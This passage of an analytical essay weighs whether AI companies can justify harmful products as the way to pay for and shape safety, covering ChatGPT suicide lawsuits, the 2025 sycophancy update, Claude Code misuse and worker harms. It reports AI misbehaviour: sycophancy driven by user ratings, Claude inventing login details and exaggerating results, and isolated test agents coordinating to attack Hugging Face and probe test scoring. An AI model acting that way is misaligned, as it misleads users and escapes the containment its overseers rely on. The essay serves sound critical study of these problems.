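# Can AI companies justify harmful products as the way to pay for and shape AI safety?

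## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that build and sell artificial intelligence. Both began with a stated mission to make advanced AI go well for humanity, and both warn that the technology could do catastrophic harm. They justify building it by arguing that selling AI products brings in the money their mission requires and keeps a careful company among the leaders of the field, where it can study the most powerful systems and influence rivals and governments. Some AI products already harm people. AI companies, AI ethicists and people who worry about human extinction disagree about whether the hoped-for gain in safety can justify that harm.

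Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion through a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026). Before ringing the opening bell, chief executive Dario Amodei said there was a "gigantic difference" between how AI would go with little attention to safety and how it would go with an obsession with safety. Nine days later, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described a $1 trillion company that was losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

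### Harm now and catastrophe later

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early account of the company's strategy, gives two reasons to take this risk seriously. The technical reason is that people may struggle to check an AI system that outthinks them and pursues goals they do not share, just as a chess novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The social reason is that rapid AI progress could upset economies and the balance of power between countries, and could set off races in which companies or governments deploy systems that nobody has good grounds to trust.

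Present harms are injuries and wrongs that AI products, or the making of them, already cause to identifiable people. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic's prospectus treats harms only as possible costs to the company. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, keeps a register of AI risks with Oxfam, which has 103 entries so far, and argues that most of the people harmed never consented and got nothing in return. Examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills eroded from relying too much on an algorithm, and a Kenyan content moderator whose job labeling toxic content was traumatic. The Dutch algorithm had nothing to do with Anthropic or OpenAI, so the register is better evidence about AI in general than about these two companies.

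A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Safety research is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend and on detecting when they do not. It includes alignment research, which aims to give AI systems goals and values that people would endorse. Capability research makes AI systems better at tasks in general. The two kinds of research overlap in practice. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare a model's answers and the model is trained toward the ones they prefer. Anthropic counts this method as safety research, but notes that people in the field debate this because the method also generates economic value. A company can therefore sincerely describe much of its product work as safety work.

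A safety-focused lab is an AI company that says reducing AI's dangers is a main reason it exists. The label describes this stated aim and doesn't guarantee that the company acts on it. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business.

Both companies are now public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires a for-profit company to balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' returns. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, lists three things Anthropic must balance: its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term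 benefit. People harmed by its products belong to the second group. OpenAI's business took the same legal form in October 2025, and OpenAI describes it as a way to ensure that mission and commercial success "advance together". That is more optimistic than talk of balancing, which implies that the two can conflict.

### OpenAI's need for billions

OpenAI was the first to make the argument, which initially concerned raising money from investors rather than customers. The company started in 2015 as a nonprofit with no products or revenue. By its own account (OpenAI, 2024), it raised $137 million in cash donations and at least $100 million in computing discounts and credits. Its founders at first thought that progress would depend more on the ideas of top researchers than on large computing clusters. OpenAI dates their change of mind to early 2017, when they began to calculate how much computing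 power might be needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Their estimate was billions of dollars a year.

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. It expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. To keep the mission ahead of profit, it capped the return of its first investors at 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to its charter came first, even at the expense of their own stakes.

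In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI wrote that it could create the most value by developing new technology, "not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. The announcement made no case for selling anything, but OpenAI's position changed about four months later, in July 2019, when Microsoft became its preferred partner for commercializing its technology. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the purpose of licensing was to fund the effort to build AGI, and that OpenAI would not license a technology if doing so ran contrary to its mission. OpenAI later wrote that by 2020 it could not raise more capital without showing that its technology could make money before AGI arrived, so it built its first product. It released ChatGPT in 2022, and by the end of 2024 more than 300 million people used it each week, most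 of them for free.

OpenAI's first product mattered less for the money it earned than for convincing investors that the company would make money later, so even a product that loses money can help raise funds. OpenAI was raising those funds to build AGI. Safety was one of three areas in which its roughly 100 employees worked in 2019, alongside capabilities and policy. The company's figures show how far donations fell short of the cost of building AGI, but not what safety research alone would have cost.

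OpenAI also had a non-financial reason to be at the frontier. In its charter, which predates the 2019 change, it declared that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first, because it was concerned about a late-stage race without time for precautions. In May 2025 OpenAI repeated the "cutting edge" sentence in a letter to California's attorney general defending its plan to restructure (OpenAI, 2025). In its 2024 account, it had also partly credited its own progress for new safety work at other organizations and for "vibrant competition" in AI products, though more competition may not be a success given the charter's concern about a race.

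OpenAI's current case puts less weight on funding. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the company's chief executive, argues for putting capable AI in as many hands as possible so that a few companies do not hold all the power. He also defends iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step so that society can adjust to each level of capability before the next arrives. On this view, releasing a product is a safety measure regardless of what it earns. But this does not obviously justify selling the product, or selling it as widely and as fast as a business would like.

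### Anthropic's calculated bet

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core views*, published in March 2023, the company based its case almost entirely on the needs of safety research. Anthropic wrote that a major reason it exists is its belief that safety researchers must work on frontier models, since some dangers and remedies may appear only in large systems. It acknowledged that this creates a "difficult trade-off," because research that needs powerful models can speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

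Anthropic's handling of its first model, Claude, shows how it struck the balance. It trained a first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. The decision to deploy rests on the judgment that a release adds less danger when similar systems are already on the market, and the document hardly mentions revenue.

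Anthropic also set out three scenarios in *Core views*, based on how hard AI safety is. If safety is easy, there is very little chance of catastrophe from safety failures, and the main dangers are larger versions of today's problems, such as toxic output, deliberate misuse and the effects of automation. If safety is hard but achievable, a serious research effort could make the difference between disaster and success. If it is essentially impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to prove that safety is impossible and raise the alarm. The case for tolerating harm now for the sake of safety later is strongest in the middle scenario. If safety is easy, a safety-focused seller has less to add, and present harms are a larger share of what is at stake. If it is impossible, selling ever more capable models helps only if the research it funds leads the world to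 stop building them.

By January 2026, commercial success had become central to the argument. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which set out the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its models, opened with the company's reasons for existing. It acknowledged that Anthropic is in a "peculiar position" because the company believes AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, yet builds it. It called this a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. It described Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success, and that success as "central to our mission" because it lets the company do research on frontier models and gives it more influence on policy and industry norms.

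Anthropic wrote the constitution chiefly for Claude and uses it in training, so the passage on commercial success also explains to a product why the company needs it to be useful. Anthropic takes the same position elsewhere. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quoted the "calculated bet" passage as the best summary of a statement that recurs across the company's website.

Near its end, the constitution qualifies the bet in terms that the bet's critics might use. Askell and colleagues think that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and "less commercial pressure". They say that competition, limited time and resources, and immature science shape Anthropic's efforts to do right by Claude and the rest of the world. They write that the company takes "full responsibility" for its actions regardless, and that many good,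 wise and reasonable people disagree with its strategy. The passage also apologizes to Claude, in case it is a being whose welfare matters and Anthropic is making things unnecessarily worse for it, but does not apologize to people whom the products harm.

### The six premises

Neither company has published its reasoning as a formal argument. A version strong enough to justify selling products that harm people needs six premises:

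1. Powerful AI is coming regardless of what any one company does.
2. Safety research needs money and frontier models.
3. Only sales secure both.
4. A careful seller makes the outcome safer than its absence would.
5. No less harmful route to the same result exists.
6. The gain in safety outweighs or excuses the harm.

Together, these premises imply that a careful company may sell the products despite the harm. Each premise could be false independently of the rest, and the companies have committed to some far more firmly than to others.

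They state outright that money and frontier models are needed. They also state, as a bet rather than a finding, that having a careful company at the frontier is better than not having one. The premise that powerful AI is coming regardless appears in the constitution only after an "if". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a longtime critic of the AI companies, attacks this premise. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), sums up the leaders' position as saying they "can't stop the train" but can race more safely than the competition. Soares is not confident about whether that is moral, or whether being paid billions of dollars along the way changes the answer, but is confident that people who take it on themselves to build such a technology are obliged to make every effort to change the circumstances that supposedly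 force them to. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic treats slowing down as a matter for the whole industry and will not do it alone.

The first premise is also easy to apply too broadly. It concerns powerful AI in general, so it does not imply that another company would have offered the same users a chatbot with the same features in the same month. That claim is about replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same thing if you did not, and it needs separate evidence.

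OpenAI's history gives some support to the premise that only sales will do, because donations fell far short of its plans. But it doesn't show that sales were the only option, since investors supplied more than the first billion dollars before OpenAI had a product. Neither company argues in these statements that no less harmful route exists, but the argument needs that premise too. If a company could get the same money and influence from a safer product, a good cause would not justify selling the more harmful one.

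The last premise can mean two things. To say that the gain *outweighs* the harm is usually to compare expected values, where expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a company lowers the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that comes to

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

lives saved in expectation, which would exceed almost any harm that a consumer product does. The arithmetic is just as powerful in reverse, because a company that raises the chance of extinction by the same amount costs eight million lives in expectation. The result therefore turns on whether the company really makes the outcome safer, and by how much, which nobody can measure directly. Many moral philosophers also believe in constraints, meaning moral rules against treating people in certain ways even when doing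 so would bring about more good. For them a large enough number does not settle the question. To say that the gain *excuses* the harm is to make a weaker claim: the company does wrong, but bad circumstances make it less blameworthy.

### Funding and positioning

The premises combine two arguments that people often treat as one. The funding argument is that product sales are justified because they pay for safety research. The positioning argument is that sales are justified because they keep a careful company at the frontier, with access to the best models and influence over rivals and governments. Askell and colleagues combine the two in a single sentence about what commercial success makes possible, but different evidence would refute each.

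The funding and positioning arguments for selling Claude are separate, and one can weaken without the other. If a foundation gave Anthropic a permanent endowment large enough for all the safety research it could usefully do, the funding argument would no longer apply. The positioning argument still would, because a company with no customers might have little influence over industry practice or legislators. If instead the only effect of Anthropic's presence at the frontier on its rivals were to make them move faster, the positioning argument would be much weaker, but sales could still pay for research that makes every company's models safer.

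The funding and positioning arguments also justify different products. The funding argument can cover any profitable product, even one unrelated to frontier research, because money is useful wherever it comes from. But it no longer justifies further sales once the company has paid for its safety research. The positioning argument covers only products that keep the company at the frontier or add to its influence. It has no obvious stopping point, though, because the company has a reason to keep advancing as long as its rivals do.

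In the positioning argument, Anthropic hopes for what it calls a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices push rivals to match them. OpenAI made a similar claim when it said it had inspired other organizations. These claims are about how other companies behave, so an account of a company's own spending cannot confirm them.

### Where statement ends and inference begins

AI companies rarely say outright that safety work justifies harm to users, and their published statements mostly suggest the opposite. Altman writes that OpenAI has a responsibility to minimize "local harms" as well as catastrophic ones, and to err on the side of caution when uncertain. Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic does not want Claude to be helpful in ways that create serious risks to the world. They also consider the risks of an overcautious Claude "just as real" as those of a harmful one,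 but the reason they give there is the good that a helpful model can do for people, not the revenue it brings in for safety research.

Critics supply the missing step. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, issued around the time of the public offering, rejects what it calls Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Its signatories are an unusual mix, including Soares, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Rumman Chowdhury, head of the company Humane Intelligence. The phrase "the greater good" is the statement's wording, not Anthropic's.

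Johnstone (2026) draws a cruder inference in *Anthropic Would Kill 50 Humans To Roll Out The Next AI Model*. Politico had reported that Anthropic was pitching a confidential draft bill to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Johnstone concluded that the threshold shows how much these companies value human life. It does not, because a rule about when the government may block a model is not a judgment that smaller harms are acceptable. But under the reported terms, this power would not cover the ordinary injuries of product use, however many people suffered them, unless they came about in one of those three ways.

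A company's conduct supports a more careful inference. If a company knows that its product is injuring people, could prevent the injuries by giving up some sales, keeps selling the product unchanged, and defends the product's commercial success as necessary for safety, then it is acting as though the injuries were worth bearing, whatever its published principles. Each of those conditions needs evidence, since the company may not have known about the injuries or may have been working on a remedy. It may also argue, as a carmaker would, that the product does its users far more good than harm, which is an ordinary defense that has nothing to do with catastrophe. OpenAI has said something close to this, describing its first products as the start of delivering AI's benefits to the public. A company that relies on this defense has to show that the product's benefits outweigh its harms for the people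 who use it and live with its effects. If it also counts humanity's survival among those benefits, it has to defend the six premises as well.

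## What harm do the products do, and what did the companies know?

Court filings, news investigations and OpenAI's own publications give a fairly detailed account of what OpenAI knew about ChatGPT and when. Less evidence is available about Anthropic, and most of it is what the company chose to report.

### Who bears the harm, and who earns from it

Most of the lawsuits are over harm to users. Suicide is the best-known example, but there are others. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died. They allege that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for her to taper off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

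The products also harm people who never use them. A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit on the grounds that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Hackers who use chatbots also harm third parties. Developing the products harms the workers who label disturbing text for low pay and the writers whose books AI companies copied to train their models.

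Some of these harms come from features that also keep people using the product, such as a chatbot's flattery, so fixing them may lose the company customers. Other harms are by-products. OpenAI, for example, earns almost nothing from a hacker's subscription and would be glad to lose the customer. The funding argument matters only for harms that the income depends on.

### Known harms, foreseeable risks and surprises

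A known harm is an injury that a company has evidence its product is causing, or will cause if released unchanged. A foreseeable risk is a kind of injury that a careful company would expect, even if it could not predict who would be hurt or when. A surprise is an injury that reasonable testing would not have revealed. If engineers watch a car's brakes fail and the carmaker sells the car anyway, the crashes are a known harm. If the carmaker never tests the brakes on wet roads, crashes in the rain are a foreseeable risk that it chose not to measure.

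A company can learn within days that a fault it did not foresee is causing harm, and from then on it is responsible for how it responds.

In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. A fault that affects one in a million of them each week would reach about 900 people. A company with that many users can be almost certain that someone will be hurt, even if it doesn't know who, so it can't treat every rare failure as bad luck.

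### ChatGPT and self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him detailed information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that when he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan so that someone would try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave one. They say his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

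OpenAI answered in court on November 25, 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said it "was not caused by ChatGPT". It also argued that Raine had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards (*OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*). Another defense was Section 230, a US law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide (*OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under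 seal.

The 100 referrals are evidence that the safeguards often worked, but they also show that ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger from the same teenager. The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts do not settle whether ChatGPT contributed to his death, because a bad answer is more likely to harm someone already at risk. That question is for the court to decide.

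Edelson PC makes two allegations about what OpenAI knew or should have known beforehand, the first of which concerns ChatGPT's rules. Under OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for self-harm content. On May 8, 2024, five days before launching the model GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the new rules, ChatGPT was supposed to let distressed users feel heard and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it in a section on taking extra care.

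The lawyers interpret these documents as showing that OpenAI removed a ban on discussing suicide to keep users engaged. But the 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, not all discussion of suicide. Under the 2024 rules, ChatGPT was also supposed to encourage people to seek support and give them crisis resources. A flat refusal could leave a person in distress feeling more alone, so OpenAI may have had a good reason for the change, though its motive cannot be determined from the wording of the rules.

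The second allegation, about testing, is stronger. The lawyers say that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They cite press reports, and no court has tested the claim yet. They also cite figures that OpenAI published in August 2025 with its next major model, GPT-5. GPT-4o handled every test correctly when testers asked for self-harm instructions in a single message, but its success rate fell to 73.5% in conversations with several turns. Edelson PC infers that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages, although people often used it for long conversations.

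On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which said the company had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI did not say when it learned this, but it knew by August 2025 at the latest. The risk was at least foreseeable before Raine's death, because OpenAI had built GPT-4o to remember personal details and hold long conversations, and a careful company would have tested it in such conversations.

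OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all needed "further refinement" in how they answered questions about suicide, according to a RAND Corporation study published the same day (Fortune, 2025).

#### How many people are at risk?

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how often users show signs of a crisis. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder turned these shares into people, using a total of roughly 800 million weekly users. For suicidal planning or intent, the sum is

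0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

people a week. For psychosis or mania it is about 560,000. If the share for suicidal planning or intent stayed the same as ChatGPT grew to 900 million users, the first number would be 1.35 million.

The figure of 1.2 million people a week does not measure how many people ChatGPT harms. Many people have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and some of these conversations may help. OpenAI also warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its methods wrongly flag some people. In a September 2025 interview quoted by Edelson PC, Altman made a rougher guess that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and later died by suicide. His estimate also does not show whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

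The estimate does matter for judging what OpenAI knew. From October 2025 on, the company knew that about 1.2 million people in possible danger were using ChatGPT each week. If it gave a dangerous answer to just one in 10,000 of them, that would be 120 people a week.

OpenAI, which worked with more than 170 clinicians, also estimated that an updated GPT-5 had cut the rate of answers that fell short of its standards on self-harm and suicide by 65%, compared with the August version. In a separate comparison on difficult conversations, experts found 52% fewer undesired answers from the update than from GPT-4o. The update scored 91% on an automated test of more than 1,000 cases, up from 77%. OpenAI chose difficult cases for this test, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. For ordinary use, it published the relative reduction but not the underlying rate, so outsiders can't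 calculate how many people still got a bad answer.

#### What OpenAI changed, and the later suits

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. It also began sending sensitive conversations to models that reason longer, a change it had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. By February 2026 it was preparing a feature that would notify a person the user had chosen when the user might need support. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, describes updates that help ChatGPT notice danger emerging over time. Edelson PC called the early changes cosmetic, pointing out that parents had to find and switch on the controls themselves and that OpenAI still did not verify users' ages.

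In one of the later cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after many of these changes. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticized death and did not end the conversation when he asked whether he should kill himself, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. One death can't show whether ChatGPT has become safer on average. But if the allegations are true, OpenAI could not call this failure a surprise, because it had publicly described the danger months earlier.

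The Habib suit is one of 33 that California courts have grouped before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. A central question, still open on December 1, 2026, is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The makers of defective products can be liable even if they were careful. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. If a court agreed, the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence, which depend much more on what a careful company would have foreseen.

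State governments have sued as well. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints filed on October 13 and 14, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of using flattery and imitating human emotion to make users dependent. Florida made similar claims in June, and a federal judge later sent its case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

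OpenAI made many changes after it learned of injuries, and by its own measurements they helped. Its timing is harder to defend. OpenAI sold a product built for long, personal conversations before it had good tests of how the product behaved in them, and it kept selling GPT-4o after acknowledging the model's weakness in such conversations.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it much more sycophantic (prone to telling people what they want to hear). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Raine had died two weeks earlier, so this update played no part in his death, although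 his family's lawyers make a similar complaint about the earlier version.

The fault came from OpenAI's training, which steers models toward answers that score well on a set of reward signals. OpenAI had added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

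Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process didn't include a test for it. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the process. The company went with the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

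Reporting by The New York Times suggests that the warning was clearer than OpenAI's account implies. Staff called the version that won the A/B test HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees quoted in the version of the article that Khaleej Times reprinted. The Decoder, summarizing the Times, wrote that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and the company ignored a vague sign of a foreseeable risk. If the Times report is right, OpenAI's own specialists had identified the model's specific fault before the company released it.

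Either way, the fault should not have come as a complete surprise. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had shown that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and that training on such preferences can make models more sycophantic. OpenAI added a training signal based on such preferences without testing whether it made the model more sycophantic.

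OpenAI acted quickly once the update was out. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat faults in a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI later acknowledged a more lasting problem, writing that GPT-4o had in rare instances failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

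The harmful feature and the commercial one came closer to being the same thing here than in any of the other cases. The Decoder reported that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT, and the version that flattered people scored well on them. OpenAI says that its goal is not to hold people's attention. Most people use ChatGPT for free, so returning users don't necessarily bring in revenue, but a growing audience helps to persuade investors. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and ChatGPT kept growing, so the company evidently didn't need this much flattery to survive, though it may have wanted the extra engagement.

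The episode also shows a weakness in the case for releasing AI step by step. On the day Raine died, Altman told a TED audience that companies learn to build safe systems by deploying them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". Deployment revealed the April fault faster than testing had. But some of the users who supplied that feedback were in distress, and the stakes were low only compared with a future catastrophe.

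### Criminals and governments

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on people who misuse their models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The criminal used Claude to help break into networks, decide which data to take and write the ransom demands.

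In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported a later and larger operation in which hackers used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations around the world and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran it. The hackers split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few important points. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or made up login details, which slowed the attackers down.

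In its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI said it had exposed and shut down more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024, including scammers, hackers and covert propaganda operations. It judged that most of these users were adding AI to old methods to work faster and had not gained new means of attack. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them.

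Both companies had foreseen the general risk of misuse. Anthropic had listed deliberate misuse among AI's dangers in 2023. It was harder to predict how much of an attack Claude could carry out by itself, and Anthropic said it was surprised by how quickly this changed. Each time it discovered misuse, it banned the accounts, warned victims or the authorities, and improved its detection. Because Anthropic did not name the victims of the espionage campaign or publish much of its evidence, outsiders have largely had to rely on its account of who the attackers were and how much Claude did.

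The companies do not profit from criminals in any meaningful way, so this harm is a by-product. But it is hard to separate from the business because, unlike the flattery in GPT-4o, it comes from abilities that make up much of the product's value. Customers pay for Claude Code because it can navigate complex software and carry out long tasks, and a hacker needs the same abilities. Anthropic can screen for suspicious use, but stricter screening will also block some honest security researchers.

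### Harm that comes from building the products

Some harm occurs before a product goes on sale. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported for Time on people in Kenya who labeled text for OpenAI through the outsourcing company Sama. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. The workers read descriptions of sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture, and some told Time that the job had left them mentally scarred.

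OpenAI needed the labels to build a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT, so these workers suffered to make the product safer for everyone else. Their exposure to disturbing text was certain because reading it was their job. OpenAI told Time that it took the mental health of its contractors' staff seriously and that Sama was responsible for their pay and support. The harm is also hard to defend as a way of funding safety, because the contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, so doubling the workers' pay would have cost OpenAI very little.

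In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of these agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic's prospectus also lists intrusions by its own agents during testing.

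OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that California sued the company on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Iowa's October suit includes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. California has a reasonable case that a break-in of some kind was foreseeable, since OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. It was harder to foresee that hundreds of them would coordinate, but a company that relies on isolation to contain its agents has every reason to check that the isolation works.

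No customer was using the agents during these intrusions, and OpenAI earned nothing from the attack, so product revenue does not explain them. A nonprofit laboratory that built and tested equally capable agents could have caused the same harm. The intrusions are therefore a harm of frontier development itself, and anyone who defends a company's frontier work on safety grounds has to count them. They also complicate the idea that safety research makes up for the harm, because testing for dangerous abilities is a form of safety research.

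### What users gain

The same products also help people, and some of the evidence for this is good. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and independent graders rated their work 18% higher in quality.

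*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) tested a tool built on GPT-4o, the model at the center of the Raine case, across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The tool checked clinicians' decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who did not. The study did not find a significant difference in how patients said they felt afterward. OpenAI helped run the study, so it is not independent evidence.

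There are also signs that chatbots sometimes help people who are thinking about suicide. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app that ran partly on an earlier OpenAI model. Thirty of them said, without being asked directly, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group and relied on self-reports, so it can't show how many of the thirty would have been safe without Replika. But the reports make it implausible that every chatbot conversation about suicide does harm.

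None of these benefits depended on the faults that did the damage. A chatbot can speed up writing and reduce medical errors without flattering people or dropping its safeguards after hundreds of messages. When OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, users lost very little. To defend selling GPT-4o as it was, OpenAI would have to compare it with a properly tested version released a few months later, not with having no ChatGPT at all. The comparison is harder for misuse of Claude Code, because the same ability helps both hackers and honest programmers.

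## Does product revenue pay for safety research?

The funding argument excuses a harmful product only if the product's revenue reaches safety research. Some of Anthropic's revenue does, since customers now cover nearly all of the company's running costs. But Anthropic estimates that safety work uses only about 6% of its research computing power. Most of the rest goes into making more capable models.

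### From sales to computing power

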